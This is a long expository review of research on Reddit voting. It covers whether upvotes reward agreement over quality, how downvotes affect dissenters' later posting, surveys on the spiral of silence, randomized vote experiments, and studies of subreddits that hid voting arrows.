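Gaudette and colleagues found that the 1,000 most upvoted comments in r/The_Donald in 2017 contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than comments with fewer upvotes. The subreddit excluded people who did not support Trump, so the study mostly compares supporters with other supporters. It suggests that voters favored the strongest statements of their shared view over milder agreement, but it is weak evidence of how they would have treated an opponent.

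Downvotes are uncommon in political discussion. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016) analysed three months of comments and found that 91 per cent of all Reddit comments had a positive score. Among comments that mentioned a presidential candidate, voters had downvoted 11 per cent. The share was 3 per cent in subreddits devoted to one candidate and 11 per cent in general political subreddits.

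The figure for candidate subreddits may be low because supporters upvote each other and few opponents turn up, or because voters there judged only quality and had little reason to complain. Party-oriented discussions fit the first explanation less well, since they also had a rate of 11 per cent, although their audiences should be more united than those of general political subreddits. Pew Research Center also suggests that moderators of candidate subreddits may have removed critical comments or banned their authors before anybody could vote.

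### Tone, quality and timing

All these comparisons could reflect how people write as well as what they believe. In Efstratiou's study, the r/ChangeMyView users wrote more long comments than the matched members. In r/SandersForPresident, for example, 12.1 per cent of their comments had at least 100 words, compared with 9.5 per cent for the matched members. Their long comments were also slightly harder to read and scored lower on measures of confidence based on word choice. The matched members were more hostile in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered insults, profanity and severe toxicity in each subreddit.

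The lower-scoring comments were less hostile, which many readers would consider better, so poor quality is a less likely explanation for the gap. But the matching did not account for style. If voters in a partisan subreddit enjoy confident, aggressive writing, moderate members could lose votes even when everybody agrees with them. The matching also left out how soon after a post people commented, which Mills found mattered more to a comment's final rank than any other variable. If r/ChangeMyView users take longer to write their longer comments, those comments would appear later and collect fewer votes.

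In r/politics, tone may have had the opposite effect. Trump supporters' replies were more negative in tone than Clinton supporters', at least when each camp replied to its own members (0.013 against 0.058 on the sentiment scale). Voters who dislike rudeness would have downvoted those replies regardless of politics. In *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) found that people were more likely to be toxic to users of different political views when commenting on links to unreliable news sites. Within a subreddit, comments on such links were on average 32 per cent more likely to be toxic than comments on reliable news. Those links appear more often in right-leaning subreddits, so a comparison of left and right can reflect differences in tone and subject matter as well as stance.

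Controlling for toxicity could remove part of the effect that a researcher wants to measure, because hostility can itself express agreement. Efstratiou and colleagues found relationships they classed as inciting and polarising more often between communities on the same side of politics (6 per cent of relationships) than between opposing ones (2 per cent). They attribute this mostly to allies attacking a shared opponent. An insult to Trump receives the same toxicity rating in r/politics and r/The_Donald, but it fits the audience's views only in r/politics.

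### Comments that disappear before the vote

Moderators' removals and bans also affect the averages. Suppose 100 people post dissenting comments in a subreddit. Moderators remove the 60 bluntest before anyone votes on them, and the other 40, which are polite and hedged, end with an average score of 4. Agreeing comments average 6, so voters appear to take only two points off for dissent. If the 60 removed comments would have averaged −3, the average for all dissenting comments would have been −0.2, and the gap about six points.

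Removal can also make the comparison fairer, if the 60 comments were spam or abuse. The archives alone can't show which effect is more common, because researchers often can't see the deleted text. Efstratiou lists this among the study's limitations. The problem is most serious for r/The_Donald and the Clinton subreddits, which had rules against supporting rival candidates.

People who expect to lose votes may also stay silent, leaving no comment to score. For both reasons, high average scores in a partisan subreddit are poor evidence that its voters tolerate dissent.

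### When scores decide who counts as a supporter

Several studies infer people's politics from their comment scores. This is reasonable if someone posts in both parties' subreddits and the researcher has no other clue, but the resulting labels cannot be used to test whether voters reward agreement.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose 400 people post in both r/democrats and r/Conservative, and each person's average score in each subreddit is either 2 or 6, decided by a coin toss. About 200 people have the same average in both subreddits, and the researcher drops them. About 100 average 6 in r/democrats and 2 in r/Conservative, so the researcher counts them as Democrats. The remaining 100 or so have the reverse scores and are counted as Republicans. The Democrats now outscore the Republicans by four points in r/democrats, even though the voters ignored everyone's politics.

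De Francisci Morales and colleagues used this rule for the 3,702 people who had posted in both Trump's and Clinton's subreddits, counting each as a supporter of the candidate in whose subreddit they scored higher. The rule is unlikely to have produced the result in r/politics, because these people were only 2.9 per cent of those the researchers identified and the scores came from the candidates' subreddits. But the researchers missed a good opportunity to separate agreement from quality, since the same people had written for two audiences with opposite views. If they had read the comments to establish each person's politics, they could have used the scores to test whether voters reward agreement.

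Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021) rely more on the rule in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*. They estimate that almost half of Reddit's political talk takes place in subreddits where less than a quarter of the content is political, and that it is less toxic there. To compare exchanges between allies with exchanges between opponents, they labelled people as left or right partly by where their comments scored higher. That may be good enough for a study of toxicity, but labels based partly on scores can't be used to find out whose comments voters prefer. Voters' preferences in political talk outside political subreddits therefore remain mostly unexamined.

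*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) still labels people as Republicans or Democrats if they post in r/Conservative or r/democrats and their average score passes a threshold. Stricter thresholds made little difference to how well a language model could guess these labels. This is reassuring for the paper's purpose, but the labels still depend on votes.

Requiring a minimum score can also exclude the people of most interest. Xia and colleagues counted a comment as activity in a subreddit only if its score was not negative. If a Republican responded to an argument by commenting in r/democrats and received only downvotes, the study would not count the visit. This could be one reason they found so little movement towards the other party's subreddits. Similarly, Efstratiou treated a subreddit as someone's home only if the person's overall score there was above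 1. This excluded members whose views had made them unpopular there, which probably made the gap smaller.

Asking people about their politics avoids the problem. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) recruited 550 people through the survey platform Prolific, tested whether they were active members of r/politics, and asked the 218 who qualified about their political affiliation. If members also agreed to share their usernames, researchers could compare their stated views with the scores of their comments.

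### Coding what each comment says

Even if every author were labelled correctly, we still wouldn't know the stance of each comment. A Trump supporter in r/politics might post a joke, correct a date or criticise Trump, and a Sanders supporter who debates in r/ChangeMyView may agree with everything in r/SandersForPresident. An author's average score combines the comments that divide the audience with a larger number that don't. If only one comment in five takes a side, and dissent lowers the score of each of those by five points, the author's average falls by just one point.

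The direct test would code the stance of each comment and compare scores within the same discussion, for example with a regression of this form:

$$\text{score} = \text{discussion average} + \beta \times \text{agrees} + \gamma_1 \times \text{delay} + \gamma_2 \times \text{length} + \gamma_3 \times \text{toxicity} + \text{error}$$

"Agrees" is 1 if the comment takes the majority's side and 0 if it dissents, with neutral comments left out. The delay is the time between the post and the comment. The coefficient β is how many more points an agreeing comment gets than a dissenting one that is otherwise alike. In the simple model, β would equal 2*a*(2*p* − 1) times the number of voters. None of the studies above ran this test on comments, though two came close.

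*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about building data centres by stance, and checked the model's labels against human ones. The model labelled 246 posts as against, 96 as in favour and 456 as having no stance. Posts against data centres received about 179 comments on average, and posts in favour about 54, but the percentage of upvotes did not differ significantly by stance.

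This is evidence against a general preference for the more common view, and it doesn't depend on labelling people by their scores. But the study included only 96 posts in favour, so it could have missed a modest difference. People also choose where to post. If supporters of data centres mostly posted in subreddits that welcome them, both kinds of post could have had friendly audiences, and the percentages would match even if every voter rewarded agreement. A fair test would need data on which side was the majority in each subreddit.

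Rizoiu and colleagues labelled the stances of comments on r/Brexit but did not analyse their scores. Eight paid workers read each of several thousand posts and comments and marked it as for Brexit, against it or neither. The researchers kept the 5,024 on which at least five workers agreed and trained a language model on them to label the rest. With an anti-Brexit majority and 815,938 comments, the subreddit would be a good place to estimate β.

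The labels are probably too noisy for a precise answer. Only 225 of the 5,024 examples were in favour of Brexit, so the model had few pro-Brexit comments to learn from. It scored 0.555 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy that weights the three categories equally. Guessing would score about 0.26. Adding examples chosen by keyword made the model worse, because people often quote their opponents' slogans to mock them. Random labelling mistakes would usually make β look smaller than it is. Mistaking a sarcastic attack on Brexit for support would do the same, because it would credit the dissenting side with a comment the majority had upvoted.

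## What voters say: surveys and interviews

Comment records don't show why people voted as they did, so researchers have asked Reddit users about their votes and the times they stayed silent. They have also read what users write to each other about voting.

### Stated motives and recorded behaviour

In *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, Graham and Rodriguez (2021) analysed more than half a million Reddit comments containing words such as "upvote" and "downvote". They found that users rarely vote, or talk about voting, as Reddit intends. Most ignore the official guidance and enforce their own rules. However, people probably write more about votes that annoy them than about votes they consider fair, so these comments may exaggerate how often voters ignore Reddit's guidance.

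Weld and colleagues surveyed 212 Reddit users about the values of their communities. According to *The Language of Approval* (2025), respondents mentioned the quality of content most often, in roughly half of all the ideas they gave. The survey was about communities rather than votes, so this result doesn't contradict Graham and Rodriguez. People who upvote a comment they agree with may also believe it is well argued, in which case asking about their motives won't separate quality from agreement.

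*Consumers and Curators* (2017) used records of people's activity on Reddit and found that only about 17 per cent of participants looked at a post's content or comments before casting at least 80 per cent of their votes. The rest ranged from people who rarely looked to people who often did. Someone who votes on a news story without opening it can't judge the article's accuracy, but can easily tell whether the headline suits their politics. The finding applies less well to votes on comments, because a comment's text is usually on the screen next to the voting arrows. About half of users voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions with the site, so a survey that counts all members equally includes many people who hardly affect the scores.

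Users of Hacker News, a technology forum, have had the same argument for years. In a thread called *The default form of disagreement*, one user replied that downvotes had always expressed disagreement, but that people seemed to stop downvoting once a comment's score was low enough. If Reddit users do this too, a comment's negative score may greatly understate how many readers disliked it.

### A survey of opinions people keep to themselves

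In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who believe their opinion is in the minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even rarer, which discourages others who hold it from speaking up. She called this the spiral of silence. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* tests the theory on Reddit, and its survey included a question about upvoting.

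The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to generate topics, because existing posts leave out whatever people are unwilling to say. They gave it the name, description and rules of r/politics and of r/worldnews, and asked for 20 topics per subreddit that would divide the members. GPT-4 then wrote two opposing viewpoints on each topic. On universal healthcare, for example, one was for government funding and the other was for market competition and individual insurance.

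Of the 40 topics, the researchers dropped seven that were confusing or lacked two opposing sides. They dropped three more after 46 active members of the two subreddits reviewed the list, then picked 11 of the remaining 30 at random. As a further check, 63 members each saw one generated topic alongside four real controversies from their subreddit and chose the one they thought least likely to appear there. They chose the generated topic 18.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

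For the main survey, the researchers recruited American adults who were active in large political subreddits. To prove they were active, participants had to identify which of three post titles belonged in their subreddit. Each person then named up to three subreddits and chose up to five relevant topics for each. For every topic, they selected the viewpoint they agreed with more, then rated how strongly they agreed with it and how strongly they thought most members of that subreddit agreed.

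The researchers classed a viewpoint that a participant agreed with as congruent if the participant thought most members agreed too, and as incongruent if the participant thought most members were neutral or opposed. The same opinion can fall into either class. Opposition to abortion, for instance, was a minority view in r/politics and a majority view in r/Conservative. The classification relies on each participant's impression of the majority, which may be wrong.

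Finally, participants imagined a post on the topic where nobody had yet expressed their viewpoint in the comments. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share that viewpoint from their main account, and how likely they were to upvote someone else's comment expressing it. The researchers discarded more than half of the 906 responses, for reasons such as failed attention checks and subreddits with too few participants. They also left out any viewpoint that the participant thought the subreddit shouldn't allow. This left 439 responses from 58 people in 12 subreddits. About a quarter of these responses were incongruent.

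### Reluctance to upvote an unpopular view

Participants were likely to upvote 83.0 per cent of congruent viewpoints and 65.4 per cent of incongruent ones, counting any rating above 4 as likely. The difference was larger for posting a comment:

| Action | Likely, congruent | Likely, incongruent | Gap in average rating | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote someone else's comment | 83.0% | 65.4% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
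| Post the viewpoint oneself | 52.8% | 27.9% | 1.14 | 0.76 |

The paper also gives 47.2 per cent for posting congruent viewpoints. This is probably a slip, since 47.2 is 100 minus 52.8. With either figure, the gap is larger for posting than for upvoting.

The last column uses a regression to adjust for how strongly people held each view, how often they post, and other differences between participants and subreddits. This adjustment reduces the upvoting gap by more than two thirds. If popularity made no difference to upvoting, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining one about 7 times in 100 (*p* = 0.07). The researchers had not included the upvoting analysis in their preregistered plan, which is another reason for caution. The evidence on posting is much stronger (*p* < 0.001).

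Every participant in these comparisons agreed with the viewpoint they were voting on. The upvoting gap therefore measures conformity, here a reluctance to support one's own opinion when it seems unpopular. We can't infer from it whether voters punish their opponents, because the researchers didn't ask how people would vote on comments they disagreed with.

Conformity of this kind would still lower the scores of dissenting comments. In the invented thread with 1,000 voters, the 200 who shared the dissenting view gave that comment an average of 0.22 each. If they reduced this by about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall from 83.0 to 65.4 per cent, the comment's total would drop from 60 to about 51. The agreeing comment already had a higher score, 110, mostly because of how the other 800 people voted, and the survey provides no data on voters in their position.

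Other users can't see who upvoted a comment, so fear of their reaction should matter less for voting than for posting. The researchers suggest that some people may feel that fear anyway. They also point out that an upvote can mean a comment is worth showing to the community, and people may think an opinion that few members share is less worth showing.

Upvotes also let quiet members express themselves. Participants were likely to upvote 53.3 per cent of the incongruent viewpoints that they were unlikely to post. They can only do so if somebody else posts the comment. Silence may partly explain why 74.4 per cent of the content shared in r/politics leaned liberal, when only 58.6 per cent of the active members surveyed described themselves as liberal. Another possible reason is that liberal members enjoy posting news more.

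All these answers are about an imagined situation. People like to think they stand up for what they believe, so they may overstate their willingness to upvote an unpopular comment, which would make the true gap wider. Or they may vote without considering the majority at all when they are scrolling quickly, which would make it narrower.

### What downvotes feel like to dissenters

For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, researchers in 2022 interviewed 20 people who had posted about gun politics on Reddit, recruiting equal numbers for and against stricter regulation. Ten participants named downvotes as an obstacle to talking with the other side. One gun-rights supporter said that a dissenter loses more karma the longer a discussion goes on and doesn't persuade anybody. This participant said the result is subreddits where everyone is on the same side and "no one understands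 where the other is coming from".

These participants were mostly describing votes they had received or feared, and people who post can't see who downvoted them or why. One participant's gun-control argument was heavily downvoted even though the subreddit favours gun control, and the participant believed hostile outsiders were responsible. A dissenter who blames a low score on closed-minded voters could be right, but might also have been rude or off topic.

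Besides downvotes, participants said they stayed away because of aggressive replies, opponents who argue in bad faith, and the strain of always being on the defensive. Most said they were open to talking with people they disagreed with, although they rarely did. The researchers warn that participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to sound more open-minded than they are.

### An instruction to vote the other way

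In most subreddits, people who reward agreement and people who reward quality often vote the same way. r/unpopularopinion asks members to upvote opinions for being unpopular, which makes it easier to tell whether they are following the rule or voting by agreement out of habit. If all members followed the rule, the top posts would be opinions that most of them reject, whereas voting by agreement would put opinions that most of them share at the top.

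Members interviewed for the 2019 study of the subreddit said many people still downvote what they disagree with. One member had never heard of the rule, and another knew it but wouldn't downvote popular opinions. The second is better evidence of habit, although refusing to downvote a popular opinion is different from upvoting it.

The researchers also observed the subreddit directly and found that young white men dominated it. Opinions that represented this group won general support and reached the front page, while minority opinions went largely unnoticed. This looks like members upvoting what they agree with, but they may also have been following the rule, since an opinion can be popular in the subreddit and unpopular in the country. A cleaner test would use opinions that are popular in both places, such as a liking for pizza, because upvoting those would clearly break the rule.

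### The case for voting by agreement

Some users see nothing wrong with voting this way. In *Why reddit style voting is actually great*, a moderator of The Motte, a forum for arguments about contentious topics, says that most people use the arrows to mean like and dislike, and that the totals accurately reflect this. The moderator says commenters object because they don't enjoy learning that their comments are disliked, and that hiding the scores wouldn't change what other members think. The moderator's own lowest-scoring comments include unpopular moderation decisions and defences of open borders, which few members support.

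The essay also argues that voting is a "pressure valve" for readers who feel a need to register their dislike. Without a downvote, they may write a short, hostile reply, and the moderator would much rather receive the downvote. Upvotes can be useful to authors too. One reader of the essay imagines spending an afternoon on a detailed response that nobody answers. Without votes, its author can't tell whether people were convinced or never read it.

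These are good arguments for letting people express agreement. A newcomer might want to know that most people there dislike an opinion, and a vote total can show that. The total is less useful for deciding which comments to show, because an unpopular comment can be correct. A downvote also lowers the comment on the page and reduces its author's karma, which a hostile reply does not. Another user wrote in *The default form of disagreement* that if people are punished for unpopular opinions, "fewer people will express them".

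One of the gun-politics interviewees took a position between the two. This participant liked agree and disagree buttons because they let people support an opinion without writing a comment, but objected to Reddit collapsing a thread after too many downvotes. LessWrong's separate agreement vote is based on the same reasoning.

It is also unclear how often people downvote instead of posting a hostile reply. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* cites earlier research in which downvoted content drew more responses, and more negative ones, than upvoted content. This shows that dissenters often get both downvotes and hostile replies, but downvoting may still replace some hostile replies, since a comment that annoys people would attract both anyway.

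### Why some subreddits hide the downvote button

Moderators can hide the downvote arrow by changing how their subreddit looks. At a workshop in 2017, researchers examined how eight subreddits had discussed hiding it. Four still hid the arrow that February, and the other four had brought it back.

Members gave several reasons for hiding the downvote button. They complained that people used it to mark differences of opinion, such as a dislike of somebody's favourite kind of music, when it was supposed to be for irrelevant content. Small communities thought they could manage without downvotes. Communities that encouraged creative work, including one for writers of young-adult fiction, worried that downvotes would discourage contributors. In busy subreddits, some readers downvoted new posts indiscriminately, and the posts vanished from the front page before anyone saw them.

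Opponents replied that downvotes help a community shape itself and get rid of spam and false posts. Some dismissed the change as pandering to people who wanted a "safe space". One subreddit restored the downvote arrow after ten hours. Other subreddits had only intended a temporary trial, or found that hiding the arrow didn't work well because people could still downvote with a keyboard shortcut or on a phone. Some members preferred to keep the arrow and display a prominent reminder that it was for irrelevant comments and not for personal opinions.

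The researchers found these subreddits by searching for phrases like "disabled downvoting", so they would have missed any that hid the downvote arrow without discussing it. Some members expected more discussion and better posts without the arrow, while others expected the opposite.

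## Experiments on votes and their effects

A comment that gets an early upvote may do well later because of the vote or because the comment was already good. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding votes at random. Random votes don't depend on a comment's content, so later differences between comments with and without them can be attributed to the votes.

### Adding one vote at random

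Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published the first large experiment of this kind in *Science* in 2013. They added one upvote or one downvote to individual comments on a small news site similar to Reddit. An added upvote significantly raised a comment's final score, while an added downvote had little effect.

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger then ran a similar experiment on Reddit, described in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal odds. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with comments, using the newest comment on the post at the top of Reddit's "rising" list.

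| | Number | Average final score after an added upvote | Average final score after an added downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | 11.0% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Comments | 96,486 | No significant change | 37.4% lower |

According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, the upvoted posts averaged a little over 32 points. Posts left alone must therefore have averaged about 29. One added upvote brought in roughly three more from other people, and one added downvote lowered a post's score by about one and a half points.

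At least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. The added votes mattered mainly for the few posts and comments that became popular. An added upvote made a post 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000, while a downvote had no effect on that likelihood. For comments, a downvote made reaching that score 46.6 per cent less likely.

The 37.4 per cent figure for comments therefore needs care. A downvote barely affected the typical comment, but sometimes stopped one that would have done very well. When Glenski and Weninger compared the whole range of scores, the largest gap between downvoted and untouched comments in the share at or below a given score was only 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found, using the same kind of test, a small but significant rise for upvoted comments, even though their average did not clearly change.

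The comment experiment also has an odd imbalance. With equal odds, each group should have contained about 32,160 comments, give or take a few hundred. The researchers report 35,704 with an added upvote, 31,830 with an added downvote and 28,952 with neither, which chance would almost never produce. If unpopular comments were more likely to drop out of the untouched group, its average would be too high and the damage from a downvote would look worse than it was. The three groups of posts were nearly equal in size, so the results for posts are safer. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments, which is the sum of the three groups with the downvoted comments counted twice.)

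### Why downvotes did more harm on Reddit

The site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied listed the newest comments first, whatever their scores, so an added vote could influence readers only through the number next to the comment. That influence is herding in the strict sense. On Reddit, a vote also affects where the comment appears. Under the "Best" ranking, one more upvote raises a new comment's lower bound from 0.21 to 0.34, and one downvote reduces it to 0.09.

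The comments in the experiment were new and belonged to posts that were just starting to become popular, so most of them were probably already visible. An upvote could do little to make a comment more visible, but a downvote could remove it from the default view. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why the downvoted comments did so badly. They did not record each comment's position on the page, so their data cannot show how much of the drop came from lost visibility and how much from voters copying each other.

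Upvotes on comments had less effect the later they came, and after an hour the effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The effect of downvotes also weakened with delay, though less steadily. For posts, the delay made little difference.

Reddit users seem largely unaware of these effects. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own. This is another reason to be cautious about what voters say about their motives.

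### How a small bias grows

These experiments show what would happen next if a few early voters voted against dissent. They are not evidence that anyone does, because none of the added votes depended on what a comment said.

In a hypothetical example, two comments are equally good, but one agrees with the subreddit and the other dissents. The first voter downvotes the dissenting comment 30 per cent of the time and the agreeing one 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise upvotes. Later voters ignore stance and would normally give either comment a net 20 votes. If the first vote is a downvote, that later total falls by 37.4 per cent, to about 12.5.

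The first votes alone put the agreeing comment ahead by 0.4 points on average (0.8 against 0.4). Later votes add another 1.5 points to the gap, averaging 19.3 for the agreeing comment and 17.8 for the dissenting one. The final gap of 1.9 points is nearly five times the gap the biased voters created directly, and most of it comes from voters with no bias. If later voters also preferred comments they agreed with, as in the additive model above, the gap would be larger.

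Some voters may instead upvote a comment because they think others have treated it unfairly. This could be one reason an added downvote had so little effect on the site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied. In a subreddit where most people share a view, though, a comment that agrees with them has more potential defenders than one that dissents. A stray downvote might then do lasting harm only to dissenting comments. Glenski and Weninger averaged over comments of every kind, so their results can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it by coding whether each comment in such an experiment agrees or dissents, then comparing how a downvote affects the two groups.

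### What authors do after losing karma

According to the usual account of how echo chambers form, dissenters who get downvoted post less or leave. In a *Journal of Marketing Research* study, Deolankar, Fong and Sriram tested whether downvotes have that effect on Reddit users in general. Jessica Fong told PsyPost (*What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit*) that the team became interested after YouTube hid its dislike counts and Twitter and TikTok tested features resembling a downvote. They found little earlier evidence on how downvotes affect the people who receive them.

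The researchers followed 17,525 users for 61 days and compared losses that changed the leading digit of a person's karma with losses that did not. A fall from 2,003 to 1,998 is more noticeable than a fall from 2,009 to 2,004, although both are losses of five points. Whether a loss changes the leading digit depends mostly on what the total happened to be, so the comparison comes close to a random experiment on noticing a loss. Simply comparing people who lost karma with people who didn't would have been misleading, because those who lost karma might be ruder, more active or more fond of arguments.

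People posted more after a noticeable loss instead of leaving the community. When a strongly worded comment's score had fallen below zero, its author used milder wording afterwards.

The extra posting does not fit well with the theory that downvotes drive people out. People may post more to win back what they lost. If so, they have a reason to write what voters like, and the subreddit could become more uniform without anybody leaving.

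However, the result is narrower than the theory. A small loss that happens to change the first digit is milder than a score of −40 and a dozen angry replies. People also lose karma for bad jokes and repeated questions, so most of these losses may have had nothing to do with dissent. The study could only follow people who were posting, so it missed anyone who had already left or who read a few threads and decided never to comment. In the gun-politics interviews, the people who complained about downvotes were mostly talking about conversations with the other side, which a person can avoid while still posting more overall.

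### More comments, but worse ones

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) also found that people posted more after a bad reception, but that their later comments were worse. The data included 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013, taken from the comment sections of four websites: CNN, the right-wing news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment.

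The researchers trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used this prediction as their measure of the text's quality. They then looked for pairs of people who had written comments of equal predicted quality and similar length, and whose past comments were similar in number and popularity. In each pair, one person's comment had ended in the top quarter for its share of upvotes and the other's in the bottom quarter. They found 35,640 such pairs on CNN.

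People whose comments were received badly wrote next three comments of lower predicted quality, while a good reception had no consistent effect on quality. Compared with their earlier pace, people posted about 30 per cent more often after a bad reception and 20 per cent more often after a good one, while those who received no votes slowed down by about 15 per cent. People who had a bad reception also became more likely to downvote others in the following week, so hostility could spread from one comment to the next.

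Voters seemed to hold a badly received comment against its author. On CNN, when such an author commented again in the same thread, the new comment's share of upvotes was on average 48 percentage points lower than predicted from its text. The gap was much smaller in other threads. Voters may have decided that the person was on the wrong side of an argument, but a quarrel over manners could also explain the pattern.

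Cheng and colleagues did not assign votes at random, and matching comments on writing quality does not rule out other differences between them. If readers like one of two equally well-written comments and dislike the other, something besides the writing must explain it, and stance is a likely candidate. Many pairs may therefore consist of a dissenter and someone who agreed with the audience, and those two might have behaved differently afterwards whatever votes they got. For example, a dissenter in the middle of an argument has more replies to answer. The researchers point out that the changes continued in other threads, which a single heated exchange would not explain.

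Their measure of quality is also a forecast of votes. On Breitbart, a well-argued comment that used left-wing vocabulary could get a low forecast because earlier comments with those words did badly. A fall in "quality" might then mean that the author had moved further from the audience's opinions. To check the measure, the researchers asked paid workers to judge 171 comments as good or bad without seeing who wrote them. The forecasts explained 25 per cent of the variation in these judgements and the comments' actual share of upvotes only 12 per cent, so neither was a very good guide to the quality of the writing. The low figure for the votes suggests that voters were responding to much besides the text, although it may also reflect the difficulty of judging single comments out of context.

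The word "negative" can also mislead. It covers the bottom quarter of comments with at least ten votes. On Breitbart the cutoff was 96 per cent upvotes, so a comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote would count as negative.

For Reddit, the study by Deolankar, Fong and Sriram provides better evidence of cause and effect, because chance largely determined who noticed a loss. Both studies found that downvoted people keep posting, which is more credible because their methods were so different. Their findings on what people write are harder to reconcile. Downvoted people could use milder wording and still write worse text, since one study measured tone and the other predicted popularity, but the websites and the kinds of downvote also differed.

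*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in six private Reddit communities over four weeks. Participants who received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to write the next day, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because people without a positive balance include those who received no votes, and Cheng and colleagues found that silence discourages people more than disapproval does. The experiment randomised appeals to good manners and incentives to take part, rather than votes, so people with more to say may also have attracted more upvotes.

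### Milder wording as moderation or conformity

Suppose someone in the car-free subreddit from the first section writes, "Only an idiot would try to live here without a car," and the comment ends at −15. A week later the same person writes, "A car is still the most practical choice for many people here." The opinion is the same, but the second version is easier to discuss. If downvotes usually have this effect, they teach people to argue politely, as their defenders hope.

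The person might instead write, "Cars have their uses, but I can see why people here do without them." This is also milder, and a program that measures the strength of language might rate the two replacements about the same. But the person has moved towards the subreddit's view, or at least pretends to have, so the next reader sees less disagreement than there really is.

When dissenters soften their wording after downvotes, it is hard even in principle to tell whether they have changed their tone or their position, because a weaker statement of an unpopular opinion is usually closer to the popular one. The distinction is clearer for people who already agree with the subreddit. If they also soften their wording after a strong comment falls below zero, they are probably responding to complaints about tone, since they have no need to change sides. A researcher could code stance separately from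 tone and check whether dissenters soften more than others do, and whether they still defend the same position a month later. The researcher could also ask dissenters privately what they think, since someone who has only learned to keep quiet would still give the old answer.

Readers dislike rudeness in itself. *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024) showed civil and uncivil comments to supporters and opponents of Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, and asked how willing they were to see more comments from the same person. On a 7-point scale, incivility lowered the average from 3.38 to 2.42 among supporters and from 3.65 to 2.72 among opponents. The experiment did not measure votes, but a drop of nearly one point in both groups makes it plausible that many strongly worded comments lose votes because of their tone, and that commenters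 gain by moderating it.

### Hiding the buttons on r/politics

Moderators of r/politics and the researcher J. Nathan Matias tested whether discussion improves without downvotes by hiding the downvote arrow, and published the results in 2018. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff later wrote that the main gain was a larger share of commenters who had not been vocal in political subreddits before. We would expect these people to benefit if fear of downvotes keeps people silent.

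The trial was a weak test because most readers could still downvote. Users of the forum Tildes discussed its limitations in *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*. About 55 per cent of readers were on mobile devices, where the downvote arrow remained, and others had turned off the subreddit's custom design. One Tildes user estimated that the change reached less than 40 per cent of voters, and noted that the researchers said they had too little data for firm conclusions.

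Any effect on the whole subreddit is smaller when only some users lose the downvote arrow. If losing it made people behave 10 per cent better, but only 40 per cent of them lost it, the subreddit as a whole would improve by 4 per cent. Everybody also still saw scores that included downvotes from the other 60 per cent, so nobody was writing in a subreddit free of downvotes. Another Tildes user thought the trial was too short to change a culture.

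Other evidence is mixed. An undated draft, *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, found that subreddits had fewer comments after hiding the downvote arrow, and that the comments were both less negative and less positive. Khern-am-nuai and colleagues found that when another public forum removed downvotes altogether, posts and replies increased, replies became more diverse and toxicity fell. Full removal is a cleaner change than hiding the arrow, but a forum that removes a feature often changes in other ways around the same time.

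### Nine political subreddits that changed their buttons

Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, studied 155 million comments posted in 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Nine of the subreddits had hidden one or both voting arrows at some point. The researchers compared the change in each of the nine with the change over the same period in a similar subreddit that kept both arrows. This method, called difference in differences, removes trends that affect all subreddits, such as an election. They also adjusted for moderation rules, including bans on trolling and hate speech.

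Two people labelled how 4,500 comments were argued, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest. A statistical model then combined the labels into three styles. "Deliberative" comments give facts and structured arguments, "demagogic" comments rely on emotion and unsupported claims, and "civic" comments appeal to a shared identity and call for specific action.

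Seven subreddits, including r/politics, r/atheism and r/Conservative, hid the downvote and kept the upvote. Discussion there became more deliberative and civic and less demagogic. In r/politics, for example, the share of comments with unsupported arguments fell from 11 to 9 per cent, while the share with factual or structured arguments rose from 47 to 49 per cent. Six of the seven later hid the upvote as well, and these changes reversed. In r/Conservative, demagogic arguments rose from 13 to 16 per cent. Two other subreddits, r/vegan and r/unpopularopinion, hid both votes at once, and their discussions also got worse.

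The best results came with upvotes alone and the worst with no votes. If voting mainly rewarded people for pleasing the crowd, one might expect discussion to improve when moderators hid both arrows. Upvotes may also reward effort, and people may put less work into a comment when nobody can upvote it.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues describe their results as mainly observational, since moderators chose when to hide the voting arrows. The researchers argue that these decisions had nothing to do with how people were arguing, but a moderator who hides the arrows because they are tired of quarrels may also start removing more comments. As in the r/politics trial, people could still vote on their phones. The study covers an enormous number of comments but compares only a handful of subreddits, and the number of subreddits determines how easily a pattern could arise by chance.

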